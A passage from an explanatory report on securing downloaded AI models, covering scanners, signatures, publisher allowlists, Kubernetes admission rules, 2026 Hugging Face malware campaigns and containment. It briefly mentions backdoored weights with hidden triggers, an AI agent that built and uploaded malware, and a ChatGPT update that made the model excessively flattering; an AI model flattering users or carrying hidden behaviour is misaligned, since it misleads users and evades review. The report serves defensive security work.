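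Thresholds can also give a false impression of precision. With only 80 complaints in the test, the first version's 9 misses are consistent with a true miss rate between about 6% and 20%, so a new version that missed 11 might be no worse. The insurer should collect more complaints for the test, and a person should review versions that fail by a small margin. Such tests measure known tasks and attacks, and may not find behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden.

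### Recording the result and controlling what starts

The pipeline stores every result under the model's digest rather than its name, because the name stays the same when the files change. Tan and colleagues propose a record that includes the file formats, any embedded code, the scan results with the tool versions, a summary of the tests, and the access the model needs when it runs. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) recommends that a model's producer sign such claims, so that others can see who made them and detect tampering. A pipeline can sign its own results in the same way.

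If the model passes, the pipeline copies the quarantined files to the model registry and recomputes the digests to confirm that the copy is exact. Only the pipeline's account should be able to write to the part of the registry that production uses. Otherwise an engineer could upload a file by hand and skip every check, which would break Microsoft's rule that "if a model hasn't been scanned, it shouldn't be pushed."

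Admission control then determines what may start. Many organisations run their services on Kubernetes, software that manages containers (programs packaged with the libraries they need) across a group of machines and starts them in units called pods. When somebody requests a new pod, an admission policy can check the request against a rule, such as one requiring a digest from the approved list. The policy checks only the text of the request, so it can confirm that the request names an approved digest but not that the files on the disk match it.

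Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes an open-source tool that adds a small container to a pod to check the model files against their signature before anything else runs. If the check fails, the pod doesn't start. Sigstore described the tool as an early version still under rapid development. The tool checks only pods that carry a particular label when they are created, so if an engineer forgets the label, the tool doesn't check the model. A cluster that relies on the tool therefore also needs a rule that rejects any model server without the label. *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster*, a talk at DevConf.CZ in June 2026, covered a similar setup that combines Sigstore's tool with policies that block pods referring to unsigned models.

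Several settings can turn an admission rule off without anyone noticing. According to Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy*, a rule has no effect until an administrator adds a binding, a second record that defines where the rule applies and what happens when a request breaks it. If evaluating the rule causes an error, Kubernetes rejects the request by default, but an administrator can configure it to ignore the error and let the request through. If the rule depends on a separate record, such as the list of approved digests, and that record is missing, one setting makes Kubernetes treat the check as passed. For a model service that handles sensitive data, both settings should be configured to reject the request.

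Cloud platforms offer similar controls. Azure has a policy, in preview when Microsoft documented it, that limits deployments to approved publishers and models. Microsoft's example specifies one exact version of a model. In its benchmark, Microsoft also recommends testing the policy after setup by trying to deploy both an approved and an unapproved model. This test takes a few minutes and would reveal most of the mistakes described above, so it makes sense to repeat it whenever the rules change.

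### The rule as pseudocode

The pipeline needs a rule for scans that don't finish. In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) ran three open-source scanners on 145 groups of test files they had built. One scanner, ModelScan, made no mistakes on the groups for which it reached a verdict, but it didn't finish analyzing 78 groups, 48 of which were malicious. A pipeline that stopped only when ModelScan reported a threat would have released all 48. The other two scanners detected every one of them, so a second scanner can be a useful fallback. The files were artificial and the results don't predict how often scans fail in practice, but they show why a pipeline shouldn't release a model just because a scanner reported no threat.

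The rule below allows a model to be released only if every check has a good result or a valid waiver. A waiver is the pipeline's record of a temporary exception.

```
decide(release, today):
    if digest(release.files) != release.requested_digest:
        return BLOCK

    issues = []
    for file in release.files:
        result = scan(file, time_limit)    # retry once if it times out
        if result == MALICIOUS:
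            return BLOCK
        if result != CLEAN:                # warning, cannot scan, too large,
            issues.add(file, result)       # timed out, crashed, no result

    if sandbox_load(release) != CLEAN:
        issues.add("sandbox load")
    for test in tests_for(release.use):
        if test.score < test.threshold:
            issues.add(test)

    for issue in issues:
        waiver = find_waiver(release.digest, release.use, issue)
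        if waiver is missing or today > waiver.end_date:
            return QUARANTINE

    if no valid approval for (release.digest, release.use):
        return QUARANTINE
    return ALLOW
```

`BLOCK` ends the request, and the team needs different files. Nobody can waive a "malicious" result, but the security reviewer can correct it if it was a false alarm. `QUARANTINE` keeps the files in isolation until somebody solves the problem or grants a waiver. Tan and colleagues use the same three outcomes and suggest measuring how many quarantine records include the team's next step. For example, an engineer can act on "File 3 exceeds the scanner's size limit; split it or request a waiver", but would have to ask the help desk about "scan failed".

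A scanner reports its result to the pipeline as a numeric exit code, and the codes differ between products. In both ModelScan and ModelAudit, 0 means the scan found nothing, 1 means it found something, and 2 means it failed. ModelScan also returns 3 when it receives no files of a type it supports. A pipeline that stops only on code 1 would release a model after a failed scan or, with ModelScan, after a scan that examined no files.

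Promptfoo's sample workflow for proposed changes has a related weakness. It discards the exit code and then counts the critical findings in the result files. If the scanner crashed on one of several files and left no result, the count could still be zero. The pseudocode avoids this by checking each file that should have a result and treating a missing result as a problem.

Large models make unfinished scans more likely. Promptfoo suggests a time limit of 30 minutes for models above 8 GB. Microsoft's *AI model security*, which describes a cloud scanner in preview, gives a limit of 10 GB per file. The insurer's 18 GB model would exceed that limit if it were a single file. Publishers often split large models into smaller files, which may solve the problem, but the pipeline still has to confirm that each file has a scan result.

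An expired waiver should stop the next release but shouldn't shut down a service that is already running. Kubernetes may create a new pod for that service whenever a machine fails or the load increases. If admission control checked the waiver's date, a routine overnight restart could take the service offline the day after the waiver expired. It is better for the pipeline to check the date at release and for the cluster to check only whether the digest is on the approved list. The digest then stays on the list until a replacement is ready and someone removes it.

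### When to block and when to warn

Kubernetes offers three responses to a request that breaks a rule. `Deny` refuses it, `Warn` lets it through but warns the person who made it, and `Audit` lets it through and notes the violation in the log. Commercial scanners have similar settings. For example, Palo Alto Networks' *Secure Your AI Models with AI Model Security* describes rules that customers can make blocking or non-blocking, with separate sets of rules for models from Hugging Face and models built in-house.

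The argument for blocking is that people ignore warnings, especially just before a release. The flagged models in Nguyen and colleagues' study show how long risky models can stay in use when nobody has to make a decision. A warning also comes too late if nobody reads the log until after the pipeline has released the model.

Blocking harmless models causes problems that the security team doesn't always see. *An Industry Perspective on Software Vulnerability Management* (2026), a review of research on ordinary software, found that frequent false alarms and awkward workflows discourage developers from using security tools, and that some developers disable tools they find too complex. Suppose an organisation releases 40 harmless model versions a month. A check that wrongly holds one in twenty gives the security team two extra cases to examine. If the check holds half of them, the team has 20,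 and managers will soon ask for a way to bypass it. A check's false positive rate therefore helps determine whether it can be used to block releases.

The best reasons to block a deployment are problems that a computer can detect with near certainty and a team can fix, such as a digest that doesn't match, a file type that isn't on the permitted list, a missing scan result or an expired waiver. A scanner finding that an unusual instruction might be dangerous is less certain, so it could produce a warning for an isolated experiment but hold the release of a customer-facing service. An incomplete model card rarely justifies more than a warning.

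New rules should start with warnings. DevOpsCube, a tutorial site, recommends beginning with `Warn` in Kubernetes to find which existing services would violate the rule. The security team can then fix those services, correct the rule if it is wrong, and switch to `Deny` on a date announced in advance. Without a date, the warning period tends to go on indefinitely. Microsoft's sample workflow for unapproved models goes directly to `Deny`, which is reasonable for a new platform but could stop live services on an existing one.

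Blocking can also fail if the engineers who release a model can edit the pipeline's settings, because they can change `Deny` to `Warn` when a deadline approaches. Changes to the blocking rule therefore need approval from someone outside the release team. The organisation also needs an emergency override for nights and weekends, which should require two people, leave a record and expire within a day or so.

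### Where to put the scans

A scan at download and a scan before deployment can use the same software and still find different problems.

| Check | What it can catch | What it will miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scan at download | A hostile file before anyone in the organisation opens it | Anything that staff add or change later |
| Scan before deployment | Files that staff have converted, retrained or added, and patterns that the scanner has since learned to recognise | Harm to machines that opened the file earlier |
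| Scan of the container image | Known flaws in the model server and its libraries | Weights that the server fetches when it starts |
| Digest check at start-up | Files that differ from the approved ones | A problem in the approved files themselves |

Some vendors place the scan late in the pipeline. Palo Alto Networks' *How to Integrate Prisma AIRS Model Scanning in CI CD Pipeline* puts it in the test stage, after the build and before deployment. This works for a model the organisation has just built, but, as advocates of central review point out, it is too late to be the only scan for a downloaded pickle file.

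A scan at download isn't enough, because the released model often differs from the downloaded one. An engineer may fine-tune it on company data, compress it to fit a smaller machine, or combine it with an adapter from another publisher. Any of these steps can introduce a new file, and some tools save their output as a pickle even if the original was in safetensors. If six months pass between download and release, an updated scanner can also detect attack techniques that nobody had reported at the time of the first scan. Approved models need rescanning after release too. Google (2025) similarly recommends verifying a model's signature when it is uploaded to a hub, when users select it for deployment and when they use it to train another model.

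The container image, the package from which a container starts, causes the most confusion. Many organisations already scan and sign their images. In the arrangement Kubernetes (2023) describes, admission control verifies an image's signature before any machine downloads the image. But the model's weights usually aren't in the image. They can take up tens or hundreds of gigabytes, so teams keep them on a shared disk or let the server download them at start-up. The image then holds the server program and perhaps the model's name.

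Because the model's weights are not part of the container image, an image scan can come back clean without examining them, and the image's signature stays valid when they change. If the server's settings name a repository without a commit, two identical containers started a week apart could load different models.

Scans that look for changed files have a similar gap. Promptfoo's sample workflow for proposed changes looks for new or altered model files in the team's own code repository. If an engineer changes only the setting that names a model on Hugging Face, the workflow finds no model file to scan and reports that nothing needs checking. Changing a model's name or commit in the settings should also trigger the full pipeline.

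One remedy is to put the weights inside the image, so that one digest covers everything. This is practical for small models, but with large ones, every server update requires storing and moving the weights again. An ordinary image scanner also may not understand model files. The alternative is to keep the weights separate, load them only from the internal registry, and check their digest before the server opens them. The production network should also block connections to public hubs. A server mistakenly left set to download from one will then fail to start, and the team will notice immediately.

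### When staff take a green result for a security judgement

Critics of automatic checks worry that people will read too much into a pass. A pass means only that the scanner found none of the patterns it looks for, but a manager's dashboard may show it as "security approved".

The experiment with renamed pickles also produced good evidence for this concern. The researchers uploaded two files in the skops format that exploited flaws they had discovered. None of Hugging Face's scanners supported the format, yet one reported "no issue", another reported "not a model", and the hub gave both files the overall label "Safe". A different exploit stayed in the queue and never received a final label. Cloudsmith's first sample rule, which holds any model whose hub scan is incomplete or whose label isn't "safe", would have stopped the queued file but let both skops exploits through.

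The researchers also surveyed 53 people who had experience sharing or loading models, and 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading a shared model from a hub that scans its files, such as Hugging Face. The sample was small, and feeling more comfortable doesn't necessarily make people careless. Still, the respondents were practitioners who rated their own machine learning expertise fairly highly, so the effect isn't limited to non-specialists.

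A pipeline can reduce the problem by showing a more specific result instead of a tick. Lan and colleagues, for example, sort scanner results into six categories, including "not applicable" for unsupported formats and "scan incomplete". For the insurer's model, the result might read: "Scanned 11 of 12 files, no known unsafe instructions. One file has an unsupported format. Test load clean. Hidden triggers not tested." This takes a few seconds longer to read, but a manager is much less likely to mistake it for a guarantee.

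The release record should also keep the scan result separate from the approval. An automatic check can confirm that the approval includes a name, a use and a reason and hasn't expired, but it can't judge whether the reason is sound. Reviewers may also start approving whatever the scanner passes, especially when they have many requests. The security team can check for this by reading a sample of approvals every few months. If most of them give no reason except a clean scan, the human review is adding little to the automatic one.

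## The case for restricting file formats and publishers

A scanner has to recognise every dangerous file, including those that use a method nobody has reported yet. Supporters of restriction prefer to allow only what is on an approved list. Their rules usually require weights in a format that can't carry code, forbid Python code from the repository, and accept models only from named publishers. Software can apply most of these rules without judging whether an unusual instruction is malicious, so staff have fewer ambiguous results to misread.

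The argument is strongest for pickle, because the format gives attackers so many functions to choose from. Many scanners use a denylist, a list of forbidden functions. An attacker can find a harmful function that isn't on the list, or reach a forbidden one indirectly. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, built a test model for each method, and both got past two leading scanners. Qin and colleagues later found that scanners can also miss a function when a pickle refers to it by a code number instead of its name. Developers can close each gap once they know about it, but a safetensors file contains no instructions to disguise.

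### What a safetensors-only rule costs

The rule works best when it applies to files, not whole repositories. Publishers who convert a model to safetensors often keep the old pickle for users with older software. Repositories with both formats accounted for 1.7 billion downloads a month in Kellas and colleagues' survey of Hugging Face. An organisation would lose many good models for no benefit if it rejected these repositories, and would bring in the pickles if it copied every file. Its internal proxy should therefore fetch the safetensors file but not the pickle. The loader also needs a setting to stop if the safetensors file is missing, since some loaders will otherwise look for a pickle.

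The rule could exclude the 929 of 10,023 repositories (9.3%) in Qin and colleagues' sample that contained a pickle file. The sample covered repositories that appeared on Hugging Face between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. Some of the 929 may also offer a safer format, so the share with no safer alternative may be lower. But they include repositories from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular had 7.2 million downloads a month, so the rule would sometimes block a model that a team has good reason to want.

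Older models are a bigger problem. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of popular repositories of any age. They identified formats by file extension, while Qin and colleagues used Hugging Face's scan results and their own checks, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But the gap is large enough to suggest that new projects have mostly moved to other formats. The rule may barely affect a team that wants a recent language model, but it could block half the models used by a team that maintains an older image-recognition system.

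A team can convert the weights to safetensors itself. Conversion usually means opening the pickle, so it has to happen on a disposable machine with no credentials or network connection, and only the new safetensors file should leave that machine. The new file's digest will differ from the publisher's, so the registry should record both digests and who did the conversion. Conversion removes any code from the file but copies the weights unchanged, including any backdoor.

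### Loaders that permit only listed operations

If a pickle can't be avoided, a restricted loader makes it much safer to open. The loader reads the pickle's instructions but allows only functions on a short list, and stops if the file refers to anything else. PyTorch has such a loader, called the weights-only unpickler, and has used it by default since version 2.6.

The restriction also blocks some harmless models, because they use functions that are not on the list. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only in pickle format, and 219 of them (15.4%) contained at least one model that PyTorch's loader would refuse. Many of the missing functions belonged to widely used libraries such as NumPy, which handles tables of numbers. Users can approve extra functions or turn the restriction off. Kellas and colleagues report that some library maintainers have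 turned it off under pressure from users whose models no longer loaded. An organisation that relies on the restriction should therefore check that it is still on in every library that loads its models.

PickleBall, the loader that Kellas and colleagues built, is meant to reduce these refusals by making a separate list for each library. It reads the library's source code to work out which kinds of object the library's models contain and which functions rebuild them. It then replaces Python's ordinary pickle module and enforces that list while the model loads. Loading takes about 2.6% longer as a result.

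In tests, PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models, some real and some made for the purpose. It also failed to load 51 of 252 harmless ones, or 20.2%. PyTorch's lower failure rate of 15.4% came from a different sample. On the same 252 models, PyTorch's loader accepted 22% fewer than PickleBall did. According to Qin and colleagues, 36 of PickleBall's 51 failures were YOLO models, a family that detects objects in images. Some YOLO models rebuild their parts with functions that an attacker could also misuse, so a list of allowed functions can't simply include them.

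A failure rate of one in five is easy to live with here, though it would be intolerable in many security tools. When a model doesn't load, the engineer sees an error immediately and nothing has run, whereas a malicious file that a scanner misses may go unnoticed for months. A company that analyses camera footage might run into these loading failures every week, while the insurer with its letters might never see one. With a restricted loader, unlike with safetensors, an attacker could still try to combine permitted functions into something harmful. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge this and say only that PickleBall makes the attacker's job harder.

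### Repository code and approved publishers

Neither safetensors nor a restricted loader affects the Python files that some repositories include, so most versions of this policy ban those files as well. The ban affects few repositories, since Siddiq and colleagues found such code in only 1.74% of them. It mainly inconveniences teams that want a new architecture before the standard libraries support it. They can wait or ask for an exception. If they ask for one, a programmer reads the code at one exact commit and copies it into the organisation's own code repository, where later changes by the publisher can't affect it.

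A publisher allowlist, which limits downloads to named accounts, protects against impersonation. In May 2026, attackers copied OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and published it under a similar name with a nearly identical model card. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the copy had over 200,000 downloads and was among Hugging Face's top trending repositories. It included a script that installed data-stealing software on Windows machines. An engineer who judged the repository by its description and popularity would have found it convincing, but a proxy that requires the account name to match an allowlist entry exactly would have blocked the download.

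The list of approved publishers should contain exact account names and have someone responsible for it. Approving a publisher only means that staff may request its models, since a respected laboratory can still release an experimental model with an unsuitable licence. The list will leave out some harmless publishers, especially university groups and individual volunteers, who may have the best models in a few specialist fields. This favours large companies, so the organisation should at least give staff a way to propose new names.

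GGUF is the hardest case because volunteers publish so many of the copies. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a Windows trojan hidden in GGUF files. An organisation can avoid this by downloading the original safetensors weights from the laboratory and making its own GGUF file with llama.cpp's conversion tools. The insurer could do this in an afternoon and would no longer need to trust a four-month-old account.

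### How a model signature is made and checked

An account name on a hub is only as trustworthy as the security of the account, so a strict policy also asks for signatures. The model-signing project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, provides a free tool that signs a whole model at once. On the publisher's side, the process has three steps:

1. The tool makes a manifest of digests that covers every file in the model's folder, including the configuration and tokenizer.
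2. It signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the publisher has. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce a new one.
3. It saves the signed manifest in a small file, which the publisher distributes with the model.

People can lose permanent private keys, and thieves can copy them, so the tool can instead use Sigstore, a free signing service. The publisher logs in with an existing identity, such as a company email account or the account of an automated build system. Sigstore then issues a certificate that links this identity to a temporary key for about ten minutes. The publisher signs with that key and can then discard it, and a public log records the signature.

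The user's side has three steps:

1. The user tells the tool which public key or identity to expect.
2. The tool checks that the signature matches the manifest and comes from that key or identity.
3. It recomputes the digest of every file and compares the results with the manifest. The check fails if a file has changed or is missing, and normally also if somebody has added one.

The user's first step, deciding which signer identity to expect, is the easiest to get wrong. An impostor can validly sign a malicious model with their own identity, so the check will pass if a reviewer takes the expected identity from the model's download page. The identity has to come from somewhere the impostor doesn't control, such as the laboratory's website, and is best kept in the publisher allowlist next to the account name.

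A successful signature check proves that the holder of the signing key or identity signed these exact files. It does not prove that the files are safe or that the signer was the real publisher, because an attacker may have taken over the identity before signing. The signature also does not cover converted files, since a GGUF file made from signed safetensors is a new file. The organisation should verify the original, convert it, and sign the result with its own key.

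### Bills of materials and undisclosed training data

A signature does not show how a model was made. An AI bill of materials is meant to supply this history in a form software can search. The G7 governments published minimum elements for these lists in 2026, so a customer can ask for a known set of entries instead of writing its own questionnaire.

Bills of materials are mostly useful after approval. Suppose researchers discover a backdoor in a popular base model. An organisation with 60 approved models needs to know which of them descend from it, and their names may not show this. If the registry includes bills of materials, one search can find those models. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recommends such lists for ordinary software for the same reason, to find affected components when somebody discloses a flaw.

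The weakness is that publishers fill in the list themselves. A reviewer can compare the listed files and libraries with the download, but can't confirm from a model's nine billion numbers that the list of training data is complete. If a publisher leaves the training data entry blank, the reviewer at least knows that part of the model's history is missing and can decide what to do about it.

CISA addressed this gap in its July 2026 guide for federal agencies, *Open Source Software: Security Principles and Practices*. According to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software*, the agency warns that without access to a model's training data and training process, organisations may be unable to establish where it came from or whether someone manipulated its development. CISA advises organisations that lack this information to treat the model as proprietary software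 with incomplete provenance and manage its risks more strictly.

The argument is that a security team learns much less from a model's open licence than from a program's. With open-source software, an agency can read the code and judge its quality. CyberScoop's *CISA issues recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security* quotes CISA's guide as saying that licences for open-source AI "do not require the level of transparency needed" to judge whether the AI is trustworthy. Æva Black, who used to lead CISA's open-source work, praised the guide, especially its advice on running unverifiable models on sensitive networks.

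Supporters of restriction can cite this advice, but it is milder than their position because CISA's guide, unlike Oxford's checklist, doesn't tell staff to refuse such models. The comparison with proprietary software is a little generous, though, because a downloaded model with undisclosed training data is just as hard to inspect and often comes without a supplier's contract.

"Stricter risk management" could mean moving the model up a tier in the review. The insurer's laboratory listed only the main categories of its training data, so CISA's advice would probably cover that model too. The fixed list of answers and the blocked network connection are sensible examples of the extra care CISA recommends.

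### How the rules would have worked in 2026

The attacks of 2026 provide a rough test of these rules. In March, an individual researcher reported a repository that posed as one of Alibaba's Qwen2 models but held no usable weights (halaali198, 2026, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*). It contained only a pickle file of about 10 KB, which gave the attacker remote control of any machine that opened it. People downloaded it 108 times in three days. Hugging Face's scanners had either reported no issue or not finished, so a format rule would clearly have done better than a scan.

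By the autumn, attackers were relying on Python code instead. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports on a campaign that Pluto Security uncovered. Seven accounts published 31 malicious repositories that imitated small Qwen2 test models. They targeted people who run models on GPU servers, and the code ran if the user had allowed remote code. The most popular repository, with 28,412 downloads, contained no model, only a script that installed a hidden cryptocurrency miner.

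Download counts exaggerate the damage, because one automated system can fetch the same files many times. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received only about $5,000. The campaign's persistence is more worrying, because 19 new repositories appeared within days after Hugging Face removed the first wave of accounts. A list of approved publishers would have needed no change, unlike a list of known bad accounts, which would have been out of date before the end of the week.

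A smaller campaign in November 2026 combined several methods. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises research by the software company JFrog, which concluded that an AI agent had built and uploaded the malicious files. A fake Llama model carried the same credential-stealing program in its Python code and in two pickle files, and its chat template attempted a further attack. PyTorch's default loader would have blocked the pickle files, and the Transformers library's restricted template rendering would have blocked the template attack, but neither would have protected a user who had allowed remote code to run.

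Five hours later, the same account published a second model that had Python code but no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for it. A rule that only bans pickle files would have let this repository in, because it had none. The rule also has to require at least one valid safetensors file and allow only listed types of supporting file. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

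| Case in 2026 | Weights only as safetensors | No repository code | Approved publishers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: fake Qwen2 model made of one pickle | Stops it | No effect | Stops it |
| May: copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter | No effect on the script | Stops it, if the ban covers every script | Stops it |
| September and October: 31 fake Qwen2 repositories | No effect on the Python code | Stops it | Stops it |
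| November: fake Llama model | Stops the pickles only | Stops the Python code only | Stops it |
| November: model without weights | Stops it only if the rule requires weights | Stops it | Stops it |

The publisher allowlist does best in this table, but the result overstates its protection because all five cases involved impostors or unknown accounts, which an allowlist keeps out. It would not stop an attacker who took over an approved publisher's account, and the hijacking of Trivy in March 2026 shows that attackers do take over trusted projects. The rules on files would still apply then, so there is good reason to have both. The table also supports the ban on repository code. Kellas and colleagues wrote in 2025 that almost all malicious models found on Hugging Face used pickle, but a ban on pickle alone would not have stopped the attacks in the table that used repository code.

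### When the block on repository code fails

A ban on repository code usually depends on one setting in the loading software, and in 2026 researchers found several ways around that setting. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes another flaw, which was present in the Transformers library for about six months, until March 2026. An entry in a model's configuration file could make the library download and run code from another repository, even if the user had left remote code off and the model's own weights were clean safetensors. The flaw affected only machines with an optional add-on for faster processing, which servers with graphics processors often have.

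Nearly three months after the corrected version of Transformers came out, affected versions still made up about 23% of the library's weekly downloads. A restriction policy therefore needs a minimum version for each loader as well as rules for the model files.

*FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes related flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. The library checked for repository code at one point and loaded the code at another, so an attacker could make it load code that the check had missed. In one variant, the attacker would change the repository in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the two steps. Pinning an exact commit prevents this variant because both steps then use the same version. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in Diffusers 0.38.0 by moving the check to the point where the code loads.

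Another Diffusers variant affected models that were already in a local folder. The library skipped the check and ran any custom code it found there. An organisation that followed good advice, by downloading models into quarantine and loading them from its own copy, would have been exposed as a result unless somebody had removed the Python files first.

The ban is much more reliable if it doesn't depend on the setting. The proxy can leave Python files out of the internal copy, so that a faulty loader has none to run. This wouldn't have stopped the Transformers flaw, which fetched its code from elsewhere, but blocking network connections would have. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) quotes Jeremy Powell, the security chief of the software company Sumo Logic, as saying that the defences that matter now are "the unglamorous ones", including limits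 on outgoing connections. An organisation that takes both steps can still leave the setting off, but doesn't have to rely on it.

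## The case for containment and monitoring once the model serves users

Advocates of containment assume that some harmful models will pass review. Neither scanners nor allowlists can certify how billions of weights will behave, and even an approved laboratory could release a signed safetensors file with a backdoor in it, perhaps without knowing. Advocates would therefore build most of the defence on limiting what a harmful model can do and detecting when it misbehaves. For example, a blocked network connection protects a company's data even if every earlier check has failed.

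Limits on what a model's server can do work even when nobody has identified the cause of a problem. If an insurer's server tries to send customer letters to an unknown address, the same firewall rule blocks the transfer whether the cause is a malicious pickle file, a flaw in the loading software or an attack that nobody has described yet. Limits also reduce the damage from honest mistakes, which are probably more common than attacks.

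*AI security experts call for stronger deployment controls* (Tarre, 2026) quotes a similar view from Tim Hudson, president of OpenSSL Corporation, whose encryption software much of the internet uses. Hudson wants systems that stay defensible even when attackers have the same tools as everyone else. He lists minimal privileges, restricted outgoing connections, limits on the rate of actions and verifiable logs, along with admission control, which acts before a model starts. He was arguing against rules on who may possess a model's weights, so he wasn't comparing containment with review.

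Another argument is that tests can't reproduce real use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for NIST by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), notes that pre-release tests mostly take place in controlled settings and that a model can answer the same input differently each time. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) cites an interview study whose title quotes a practitioner: "we have no idea how models will behave in production until production".

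### Limiting what the model can do

A model server answers requests but rarely needs to open a connection of its own, so the network can block all outbound connections except the few the service requires, such as one to the logging system. This rule should cover internal addresses too, or malicious code on the server could attack the company's other machines. A firewall outside the server should enforce it, because code that has taken over the server could switch off a rule stored there.

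Data can still leave in the model's answers. If an application automatically displays images from web addresses in an answer, the user's browser may contact an attacker's site even though the server can't. Showing these addresses as plain text prevents this.

The server's account should be able to read the approved model files and do very little else. The server doesn't need the password to the customer database, because the application can look up a record and pass on only the part the model needs. Any credentials the server holds should expire quickly, so a thief has little time to use them.

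When a model can use tools, such as a search function or a payment system, a separate program should check each action the model proposes against the permissions of the person who made the request. The program can also limit amounts and frequency. If a support assistant can issue at most 20 refunds a day, each up to $50, an attacker who fully controls the assistant's answers can take at most $1,000 a day in refunds.

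Logs are useful as evidence only if the model and its server can't alter them. The server can send its records to another system, using an account that can add entries but not change or delete them. Malicious code on the server could still send false entries, so the firewall and the application should keep their own records of connections, requests and tool use. Each entry should include the model's digest so investigators can tell which version gave an answer.

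Inputs and outputs are easiest to check when the task is narrow. The insurer's application accepts only five categories, so it can reject any other output. An assistant that writes free text needs a looser check, such as a search for account numbers or a second model that evaluates each answer. These looser checks block some acceptable answers and let through some bad ones, including most incorrect answers that look normal.

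Finally, the team needs a rehearsed rollback, a way to return quickly to the previous version. The team has to keep the old weights, template, server software and settings together, since old weights may not work properly with a new template. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a rollback that took about 24 hours. An update had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, so the company changed the model's standing instructions on a Sunday night to reduce the problem, then began the full rollback on Monday. Most organisations run far smaller services, but they may also have less practice at rollbacks.

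A rollback doesn't solve every problem. If malicious code has stolen credentials, the team also has to revoke them and isolate the machine. If the old version descends from the same base model as the new one, both may contain the same backdoor. The insurer plans to keep enough trained staff to sort letters by hand, which is slow but works in either case.

### Releasing a model in stages

A staged release exposes the model to real requests before all users depend on its answers. In a shadow test, the server sends each live request to both the current model and the new one. *Shadow tests*, documentation from Amazon Web Services, explains that users receive only the current model's answers, and the operator can discard the new model's answers or log them for comparison.

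The insurer could run such a test for a month while staff continue to sort the letters. It would then have about 12,000 pairs of human and machine decisions, compared with 1,000 in the original test. The model would need the same network limits as in full service, because it would already be reading real letters. If the model has tools, the team should disconnect them or replace them with harmless imitations, since a copied refund request could produce a second refund.

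*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) offers some evidence that shadow tests find additional faults. In its experiment with embodied agents, which are AI systems that control a body such as a robot, isolated tests completely missed one class of fault, unstable behaviour when the agent retried a task, which shadow tests exposed under live timing. A letter sorter has fewer ways to fail than a robot, so it may gain less from shadow tests. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) proposes putting every change through such stages, including a new serving engine or a more compressed copy of the weights, because these can also change a model's answers.

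The next stage is a canary release, in which a small share of users receive the new model's answers. For changes to a model's instructions, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests sending 5–10% of traffic to the new version for 24 to 48 hours and rolling back if results get worse. Otherwise, the team increases the share in steps until the new version serves everyone.

The team has to measure the two versions separately. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a new version serves 5% of traffic and fails on 20% of its requests, but the error rate for the whole service is only 1%, which may look like ordinary noise. Google also warns against comparing last week's results from the old version with this week's from the new one. After a storm, for instance, the insurer would receive many more claims, so only letters from the same days make a fair comparison. Canary releases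 are standard for ordinary software, but *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that researchers have done little formal study of how well they work for models whose input data is changing.

A canary release also reveals only what the team measures. OpenAI had tested its flattering update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It now says it will treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when user tests look good.

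### What can be caught before and after serving begins

Review and monitoring differ most in who has already come into contact with the model by the time they find a problem.

| Harm | Before serving: what can catch it, and how soon | Exposed by then | After serving begins: what can catch it, and how soon | Exposed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that runs on loading | Static scan, before the first load; monitored test load, within minutes | Nobody, or one disposable machine | Alert about a blocked connection, within minutes if the code tries to connect | Test machines, the live server and any credentials on them |
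| Code the loader fetches | Reading the Python files before the first load; network block during the test load | Nobody, or one disposable machine | The same alert, when the server starts or restarts | The live server and its credentials |
| Flaws in the loading software | Version check, for known flaws only | Nobody | Crash or unusual activity, within minutes; public disclosure, perhaps months later | Every machine that opened a crafted file |
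| Hidden instructions in a template | Comparison with the original template, before the first request | Nobody | Output check or complaint, some time after a request meets the condition | Users whose requests met it |
| Altered behaviour in the weights | Behaviour tests, if they happen to include the trigger | Testers only | Output check or complaint, after days, months or never | Users who received the altered answers |

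The first three harms can occur before the service has any users, so monitoring comes too late to be the main protection against them. An alert may limit the damage, but it can't undo the theft of a password. Containment still helps if the organisation applies it from the first time it loads the model for testing.

Monitoring has the most to offer for altered weights, because live traffic contains far more requests than any test and so has more chances to reveal a rare fault. (Whether better tests can find hidden behaviour before release is a separate dispute.)

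### A fault that appears once in 100,000 requests

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one request in 100,000, and these requests arrive at random. The chance of at least one harmful answer in *n* requests is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ. The figures below, except those in the last row, are for a service that receives 50,000 requests a day.

| Requests | Number | Chance of meeting the fault |
|---|---|---|
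| Test with representative prompts | 3,000 | 3% |
| Canary with 5% of traffic for two days | 5,000 | 5% |
| One day of full service | 50,000 | 39% |
| One week of full service | 350,000 | 97% |
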